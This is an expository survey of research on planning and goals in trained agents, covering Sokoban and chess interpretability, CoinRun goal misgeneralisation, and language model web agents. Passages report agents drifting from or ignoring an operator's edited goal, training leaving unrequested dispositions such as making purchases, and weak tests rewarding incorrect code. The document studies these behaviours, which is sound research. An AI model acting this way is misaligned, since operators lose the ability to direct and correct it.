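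After a billion training steps, a network with repeated computation solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. A large network without repeated computation solved 96%, and an agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from little data and do better with more time to think, and their network did all three. It solved considerably more levels when it had to wait before its first move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at 4.7% when the network receives the opening picture ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a retrained copy and reports that the benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps. It then grows on hard levels but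 shrinks on medium ones, presumably because the network learns to solve those without the extra time.

If a network plays better when given extra time before it moves, that is better evidence of planning than a high score, because a fixed table of actions would not improve with extra time. But the improvement shows only that the network uses the time for some computation. It could be refining rules of thumb without predicting where any box will end up.

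### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. To count as planning, they required the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These moves happen later in the level, so the current picture doesn't show them. Probes given only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for the square did far better than probes given the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the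 predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

The decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of its later actions. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is the weakest part of the case, because it rests mainly on examples like the blocked route.

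A network might also store a forecast of its own behaviour without using it. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the stored numbers so that the squares on the short route read as "never", and added an arrow pointing along the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, followed in brackets by the rates for edits of similar size in random directions.

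| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random edits varied widely in their effects, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 originals. But the gap in the third layer is too large for either to explain, so the agent does act on the plan decoded with the probes.

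Timing during training also supports this. Bush and colleagues tested a copy of the network saved after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also tended to improve more when given extra computation time.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the procedure by examining the network's weights. Its three layers have a total of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the whole board. The researchers classed 59 of these as path channels. A typical path channel represents one direction, and a high number at a square means that a box on that square will move that way, so the plan can be read almost directly from these channels. Most of the other channels hold the next move, mark objects such as targets, or have no clear meaning.

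Some filters respond to boxes, the agent and targets, and start a route by marking the first squares next to them. Other filters extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop the route from extending through them.

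The same filters also let the network abandon a dead end. When a route runs into a wall, they spread the negative numbers back along it, square by square, until the route is weak enough for an alternative to replace it. In one level, a route growing backwards from a target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back to an earlier junction, and a different branch grew from there to meet the route from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept trying to connect the two ends through the wall.

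When channels for two different directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are active at first, but a slight advantage for one soon grows until the other disappears. Cutting the connections between the two channels left both routes active.

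Measurements by Taufeeque and colleagues support this account. They erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute that information from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

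They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Across 10,000 moves, editing the box and agent path channels together worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the channels that hold only the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels come just before the output, so that result is weak evidence about planning. Editing box channels alone worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. Editing agent channels alone worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. Both rates are lower for the agent channels because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing anything.

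This training seems to produce the procedure reliably. Four other networks with different random starting weights developed the same kinds of channels and filters. The pattern of mutual suppression appeared within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. Knowing the procedure also helped to fix a failure on boards much larger than the ones in training, where routes faded before they reached their targets. Strengthening the filters that extend the routes let the network solve a 40-by-40 level.

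### Does the Sokoban network have an evaluation function?

The filters that extend routes encode where a push will take a box, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible moves. Together they form at least part of a world model, although the training method didn't require one. It is less clear whether the network also has something that scores outcomes.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels partly play this role, and compare the numbers in them to action values. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, both spread along the route, and the network chooses the strongest direction. They therefore conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a learned value function that differs from the training reward.

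In training, the network's reward was -0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, so a correct action value would be lower for a longer route. But the path channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because its two ends tend to meet sooner.

To confirm this, the researchers designed a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's stored numbers, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although it needed six more pushes. When they left three squares out of the longer route and two out of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. Each route led to the same outcome in both tests, and only the amount of planning left to do had changed.

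This makes it hard to fully accept the comparison with a value function. An evaluation function gives an outcome the same score however the planner came to consider it. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the number at a square reflects whether a route passes through it, how well established that route is and how strongly it competes with others. No separate part of the network scores finished plans. The network searches for ways to get boxes onto targets, but that goal is mostly built into how routes start, grow and stop. Whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

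An engineer could probably redirect the boxes by changing which squares the network treats as targets, much as a user gives a goal-conditioned policy a new destination. But the network has no list of scores that an engineer could edit to make the agent avoid the left side of the board or give more weight to the number of steps. Those changes would require altering the filters that construct routes.

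The network has a critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues suspect works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, its evaluation depends on a plan the network has already made, whereas a planner uses evaluations to choose its plan. The critic's output also has no effect on the agent's moves after training.

Some behaviour remains unexplained, such as how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. The design may favour this kind of solution, since each stored grid matches the board and information travels between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more ordinary network that plays Sokoban, and in a network of the repeated kind that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

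### Look-ahead in a chess network

Like AlphaZero's, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero is trained to match how often a tree search visited each move, and so to compress the results of the search into a single pass through the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search. The network has about 109 million parameters in 15 layers and reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass per position.

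The paper's dataset contains about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. After the pawn captures, White gives checkmate by moving a rook to the edge of the board, which is the third move counting both players' moves. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't foreseen the rook move.

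The main test was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to a puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards, then replaced the internal numbers for one square in one layer of the original run with those from the altered run. If this changed the network's answer, the replaced numbers had carried information that the answer depended on.

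The destination square of the third move mattered far more than most other squares. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. One would also expect the altered square and the first move's destination to matter. Among the remaining squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

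One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the single entry for that connection to zero, out of 4,096 in the head's attention pattern, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This effect was much larger than that of zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

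The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. This doesn't establish that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

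Cruz can't rule out that Leela is doing sophisticated pattern matching. Some of the network's components respond to particular patterns of captures, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Neither study locates an objective that the network uses to compare lines, so the evidence for mesa-optimisation is weak, even though the evidence for learned look-ahead is strong.

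### Winning moves that the network discards

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network using the logit lens. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

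In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but no longer did by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

The look-ahead still works in these positions. The patching, attention and probing experiments gave the same pattern of results as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the final probability of the winning move was 5.8%, and cutting the single attention entry lowered it to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was raising the right move's probability, but something else outweighed it. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first until the last processing stage of the last layer.

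Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. They measured this preference with hand-written formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. The later layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

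The next step was to shift the network's activations in the direction that reduces the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. Doing this near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The version tuned on the full set solved 519 puzzles that the original network had missed, and missed 129 that the original had solved.

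This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it may not be the whole explanation. With the same adjustment, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had failed at every layer, where there was no correct answer to restore. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so making the network bolder should raise its score on them in any case. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements the preference, and they tested its causes in only one version of Leela.

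Leela's network has a second output, the value head, which estimates a player's chance of winning. The researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the policy's chosen move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its estimate was better for the correct move. The figure is high partly because they had kept only puzzles in which the network plays the rest of the winning line correctly once given the first move. Even so, the two outputs favor different moves in most of these puzzles, although they share almost all of the network's layers.

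Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. A badly chosen training objective therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, since the policy would have learned to play the sacrifice if these positions had appeared in training. They probably never did, and a habit that works well in most games carried over to positions where it gives up a win.

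### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

Leela's caution is still recognisably a way of trying to win. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes trained agents whose behaviour suggests a different goal. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else, which excludes agents that just get stuck.

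One test for goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some goal and that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the goal explanation gives the path a higher probability on average but the reward is still low. In a small grid where the reward had moved, the goal explanation was millions of times more probable for an agent that went to the reward's old location. Another agent had memorised its route and got lost from a new starting point, and the fixed rule fitted its path better.

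Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

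Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without those levels, the agent collected the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence.

Other games produced similar errors. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This resembles the red-door example, except that the researchers couldn't say whether colour or shape was "right" without knowing what the designer wanted. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including those it had no use for.

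These results don't show whether the agents search internally. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A reactive policy that has learned to run right is enough to explain the CoinRun result.

Researchers tested what the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had each learned. To test the critic, they collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, and recorded the value it assigned to each. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be.

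Researchers tested the actor by making the end wall passable. The critic's value was highest just to the left of the wall, so an actor aiming for the highest value would stop there, or come back after going through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The designers had rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall, and the actor simply moved right.

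This happened even though the actor had learned with the critic's help. In training, moving right led towards the coin, the wall and higher values, so nothing required the network to distinguish the three. Langosco and colleagues attribute the split between actor and critic to differences in what each learns most easily. However, "move right" may not be the actor's goal. The agent had never been beyond a wall, and it may have continued right only because that was its usual action when nothing was in the way.

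### When the policy and the evaluator disagree

If an agent acts without an external search, its policy determines the goal it pursues. The CoinRun agent left the position its critic rated highest, and Leela's policy plays the quiet move even when the value head rates the sacrifice higher. In both cases, the policy chooses the action without using the evaluator's output. An engineer who studied only the CoinRun agent's critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

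An external search changes this by making the choice of move depend on the evaluator. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles with different amounts of search. With the smallest amount, the engine plays the policy's top-ranked move, which is wrong. With enough search, it finds the winning move. It needs less search if it takes its initial move probabilities from the second-to-last layer, before most of the forgetting occurs. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's probabilities work better.

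The policy therefore still matters, because it affects how much search is needed before the evaluator overrides it. The two-move example used earlier for MuZero gives a rough estimate, although Leela's settings differ. In that example, the search would first try a move with a prior of 5.8% after about 75 simulations, compared with 1,600 for a prior of 1.0%. These are the probabilities of the winning move in the checkmate puzzle with and without the crucial attention entry. Look-ahead that was too weak to change the policy's choice could still greatly reduce the amount of search needed.

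More search helps only if the evaluator has generalised better than the policy, as it had in Leela. A planner that scored positions with CoinRun's critic alone would run to the end wall and stay there, which is no closer to what the designers wanted than running through the wall. An accurate reward model would add 10 points for any coin within the planning horizon, but the planner might still skip the coin because the critic learned in training to predict almost the same reward at the wall.

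## Where are the goals of language model agents?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes the text so far, called its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a command to click a link. The program then carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next round.

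Producing one token looks reactive, because a single pass through weights fixed by training turns the context into a prediction, like Millidge's f(s; φ). But each new token becomes part of the context for the next one, so the model can use its own text as working space. Before clicking a link, for example, an agent can list three options, write down where it predicts each will lead, and compare them to pick the most promising.

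A language model that compares its options in writing is still not a planner in the way MuZero is, because its final choice need not follow from the comparison, whereas MuZero's search program determines the move. The text may not even describe the computation behind the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

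### Three places for a goal

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an external disk in an online shop. From the home page, the agent could open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "disk" into the search box.

The most obvious place for the goal is the context, which contains the user's request. If the user asks for a printer instead, the agent's actions change without any change to its weights, much as a goal-conditioned policy responds to a new goal input. Ordinary language can express a wider range of goals than a photograph or a destination can. The user can ask for the cheapest disk, or add that the agent must not buy anything.

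Training can also leave goals, or at least dispositions that resemble them, in the weights. If most of the shopping tasks in training ended with a purchase, the agent might try to buy a disk when the user asked it only to find one. This tendency isn't written in the prompt, so nobody can remove it by deleting a line from the prompt.

Finally, a program outside the model can score the candidate actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three clicks to illustrate such a system, WebDreamer. A language model describes what would happen after each action. Another call to a language model rates each description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings. In the illustration, "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent opens it. An engineer could add a rule that gives 0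 to any action leading to a payment page. That would block an unwanted purchase without changing the model's weights, as long as the simulation predicted the payment page and the model had proposed another action.

### When the context contains two goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. All the agents they evaluated drifted more when the task was long, required adapting and put them under pressure to pursue something else.

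Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with later models. Each agent managed a fictional hedge fund, and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, told it to maximise profit. Over 30 steps it also received messages pressing for the opposite, such as emails from stakeholders worried about the environment. The stocks that were good for profit were bad for emissions, so the researchers could measure drift from the portfolio:

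drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

Scores range from 0, for a fund invested entirely in the right stocks, to 1, for a fund invested entirely in the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted. The newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 families, stayed at 0 apart from minor fluctuations.

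Most of the models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its 30 previous steps in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The "thinking" versions of Claude and Gemini, which write out reasoning before they act, usually identified the right goal but had trouble bringing the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

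In another experiment, each agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit.

This is close to the devaluation test for rats, but the old goal can survive here, whereas the delivery robot's old numbers are gone once an engineer edits its list. After somebody edits a system prompt, the agent's earlier trades and messages remain in the context, and a network trained to continue text may continue the pattern. The edited sentence is therefore only one of the inputs that determine which goal the agent pursues.

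Some of the drift was probably just confusion about the instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Resistance to drift also did not depend simply on a habit of obeying the operator. The Gemini models handled the edited prompt well, but they mostly followed the user when a user message openly contradicted the system prompt. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, with two opposed goals and models from 2025 or earlier. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of a hospital queue, most of the models recovered from inherited drift.

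### What an automatic checker leaves behind

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In a coding task, the model writes a function, the checker runs a set of tests on it, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The update works like the one for the delivery robot's turns, and it receives only this reward from the checker.

After training, the developers deploy the model without the checker. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) similarly proposes a training method in which a world model and a critic help calculate the updates, but only the policy remains in the deployed agent. The paper contrasts this with WebDreamer, which needs its policy, world model and evaluator whenever it acts.

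It is harder to know what that policy has learned. It has probably learned habits that helped answers pass, such as trying unusual inputs or rereading the specification. It needn't have learned an internal copy of the checker, or a goal of writing correct code. Suppose the tests for a shop's discount function only include orders under £100. A function that works for every order and one that fails above £100 earn the same reward, so training can't favour the correct one, just as it couldn't favour going to the coin over going to the wall in CoinRun.

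A coding agent can run tests while it works. The tests provide outside information, but the policy still decides whether to run them and what to do when one fails. If a separate program instead generates ten versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the tests serve as an evaluation function, and replacing them could change which version is kept.

Rewards can be used to train an agent's world model instead of its policy. *RLVR-World* (2025) used automatically checkable rewards to train a language model to predict the results of actions on websites. In the web agent, one model proposed actions, the trained model predicted their results, and another model scored those results against the task. The training improved the world model, and the agent performed significantly better than with a world model trained only on examples.

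### Adding a world model and a scorer

WebDreamer showed early on that this arrangement could work. With GPT-4o in every role, it completed 37% of 100 sampled tasks on real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted directly. Simulation also lets an agent evaluate actions that can't be undone, such as placing an order, without taking them. The gain over acting directly shrank when WebDreamer simulated two or three steps instead of one, because the model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, groups WebDreamer with other systems that look one step ahead.

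A more recent system, *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026), separates the roles more cleanly. It is designed for research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. At each step, the agent's own model proposes several actions. A second model, the simulator, predicts what each search or page visit would return. A third, the estimator, scores the history so far with the predicted result added. Seer carries out only the highest-scoring action and adds only the real result to the context.

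The simulator takes the search query or page request as its input, without the rest of the conversation, and learned from 700,000 real requests and responses. It is therefore a world model in the fairly pure sense that its training didn't depend on whether an answer was right. The estimator learned from complete research sessions. Every point in a session that ended in a wrong answer had a target score of 0. In a successful session, the target was

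0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of steps still to go, so a history four steps before a correct answer had a target of about 0.81.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, Seer with 32 candidates per step raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 13.6% to 41.7% and that of a 9-billion-parameter model from 22.3% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues also tested several partial versions of Seer, which help show where the gain came from.

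| How the agent chooses | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| Makes four full attempts and takes a majority vote | 21.4% | 35.9% |
| Estimator scores four actions without predicted results | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Estimator scores four actions with predicted results (Seer) | 29.1% | 35.9% |
| Estimator scores four actions with their real results | 38.8% | 45.6% |
| Seer with 32 candidate actions | 41.7% | 50.5% |

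Much of the improvement comes from the trained scorer alone. Predictions add another 5 or 6 points, and real results would add about 10 more. The percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so 6 points is only about six questions. However, predictions helped seven of the eight models tested and made no difference to the other.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the smaller model's ability, because the simulator and the estimator each have 9 billion parameters. The 9B agent's gain is more persuasive, since its simulator and estimator are no larger than the agent itself. Considering more candidate actions didn't always help. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% on its own, 62.1% with four candidates and 57.3% again with 32. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a wider search gives the estimator more chances to overrate a bad action.

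Seer's goal is partly in the user's question and partly in the estimator. If the user adds "rely only on official sources", the agent's proposals may change. But the estimator learned to predict quick, correct answers, and its training targets did not penalise unofficial sources, so it might well give the highest score to an action that breaks the new instruction.

### Do the predictions have to be right?

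*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that WebDreamer's gain shows a language model can foresee the results of its actions. Chen and Chen built a similar planner for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and used one language model both to predict the result of each action and to rate it. Then they kept the planner the same and replaced the predictions with other notes.

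A prediction can mislead an agent. In one example, the agent has to examine a CD under a lamp and is standing at the bin where it has just found the CD. Without predictions, the model Llama-8B correctly rates "take the CD" highest, at 7.34. It then predicts that "go to the bin" would lead to the bin and reveal the CD, which raises the rating for that move from 6.82 to 7.47. The agent chooses to go to the bin, which does nothing because it is already there.

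Across 1,590 single decisions, showing three models the true result of each action raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Showing them their own predictions instead changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The larger models, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, did so for only about a quarter, but the impossible actions they recognised were mostly ones they already rated lowest.

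Over whole games, however, predictions did help. The table gives results for Qwen-27B on 134 games.

| Note attached to each possible action | Games solved |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 90.3% |
| The true result | 88.8% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 86.6% |
| Predictions attached to the wrong actions | 76.1% |

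When the agent went somewhere new because it predicted the object it needed would be there, it was right only 32% of the time. Yet the predictions helped the agent as much as true information did. Just reminding the agent of what it had seen gave two thirds of the benefit. Chen and Chen conclude that a prediction mainly restates what the model already knows about an action, and that this is useful when the relevant facts are scattered through a long history.

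An agent of this kind still counts as a planner, but its success is poor evidence that its world model is accurate. A prediction can add new information when it comes from a model other than the agent's own. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it used Qwen-27B's predictions. Seer's simulator, which was trained on real responses that the agent's own model never received, may help for the same reason.

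### Looking for a map and a plan inside the model

An agent without these extra parts might still represent its goal and surroundings internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze as a grid of symbols and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time after brief reasoning. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to dense with walls. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 mazes and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

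The agent made no mistakes in open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door made fetching a key an intermediate goal, the agent got the key and reached the final goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal, the agent took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. That would be an example of a disposition in the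 weights, but the prompt could also explain the behaviour, because it still described how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must collect a key before opening a door. Repeating the test without those sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

To look for an internal map, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason. They then trained a small neural network to classify each square from these activations as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. This probe's accuracy was highest in the 11 × 11 mazes, where it classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at identifying walls. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy dropped from about 75%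 to 60%.

Arghal and colleagues next asked whether the agent's mistakes were consistent with the map they had decoded. If the agent misrepresents the goal's location, a move in the wrong direction may still be an attempt to reach it.

| Maze size | Moves that are optimal in the real maze | Moves that are optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
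| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map accounts for 58% of the mistakes. The researchers take this as evidence that many errors come from an imprecise internal map of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is suggestive, but the agent's moves fit the real maze at least as well as the decoded one at every maze size. Some mistakes would also match an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The fit improved when the researchers considered up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, though allowing more positions makes a match easier to find.

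Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, the probe did better with the activations from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because real routes often continue in a straight line. The model seems to represent a rough route at first and then mainly the next step.

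These results don't show that the model uses the map or the plan. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change the move, but doing that for the symbols of the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze. The Sokoban studies provide stronger evidence, because editing the decoded plan sent the agent along a different route.

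The evaluation covers one fairly small model in a simple, fully visible world. The researchers also tried mazes partly hidden by fog. GPT-OSS-20B did badly in them, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, which backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

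### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A much smaller task provides better causal evidence of planning. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, so it had not improvised until the last word and then found a rhyme.

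When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted word. The same intervention had no effect at other positions. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

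The planned word works like a small, temporary goal, because the model represents it before acting and it affects the choice of several later words. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simpler techniques could steer rhymes and answers to questions in many other models, so this behaviour isn't limited to one model. The paper also points out that rhyming takes little planning, and that fairly simple poetry programs did it well. The experiments show that the model selects a target and writes towards it, but not that it considers several complete lines and compares them.

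### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun argues that language models don't really plan. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that a system needs to predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable of doing this". On this view, reasoning is a search through a model of the world. A language model has no such model to search and just produces the next token, so writing out a chain of thought is a very inefficient substitute. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because he left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs.

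"Completely incapable" is too strong. About three quarters of the time, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B correctly predicted that an action would fail, and Claude's choice of a rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. Seer's simulator is itself a language model, and its predictions improved the choices of seven of eight agents. This result fits LeCun's view that agents benefit from a world model and search, but not the view that a language model can't supply the predictions.

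The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that language models often predict consequences badly and that an agent's success can make its foresight seem better than it is. In ALFWorld, even the larger models were poor at predicting which objects they would find. The results from the fogged mazes also support this weaker claim. These experiments used small open models or, in one case, a model that newer ones have replaced, so they can't establish a limit on what the strongest current models can do.

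LeCun makes a large exception for coding and mathematics, where reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. To fix a program, an agent has to predict how a change will affect the rest of the code, and may have to compare several possible changes first. If language models can do that well, they can predict the consequences of actions in at least one demanding setting. LeCun's argument is more plausible for factories and robots, where much of what happens next is hard to put into words, and none of these experiments took place outside text and web pages.

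## Does a planning agent pursue its reward?

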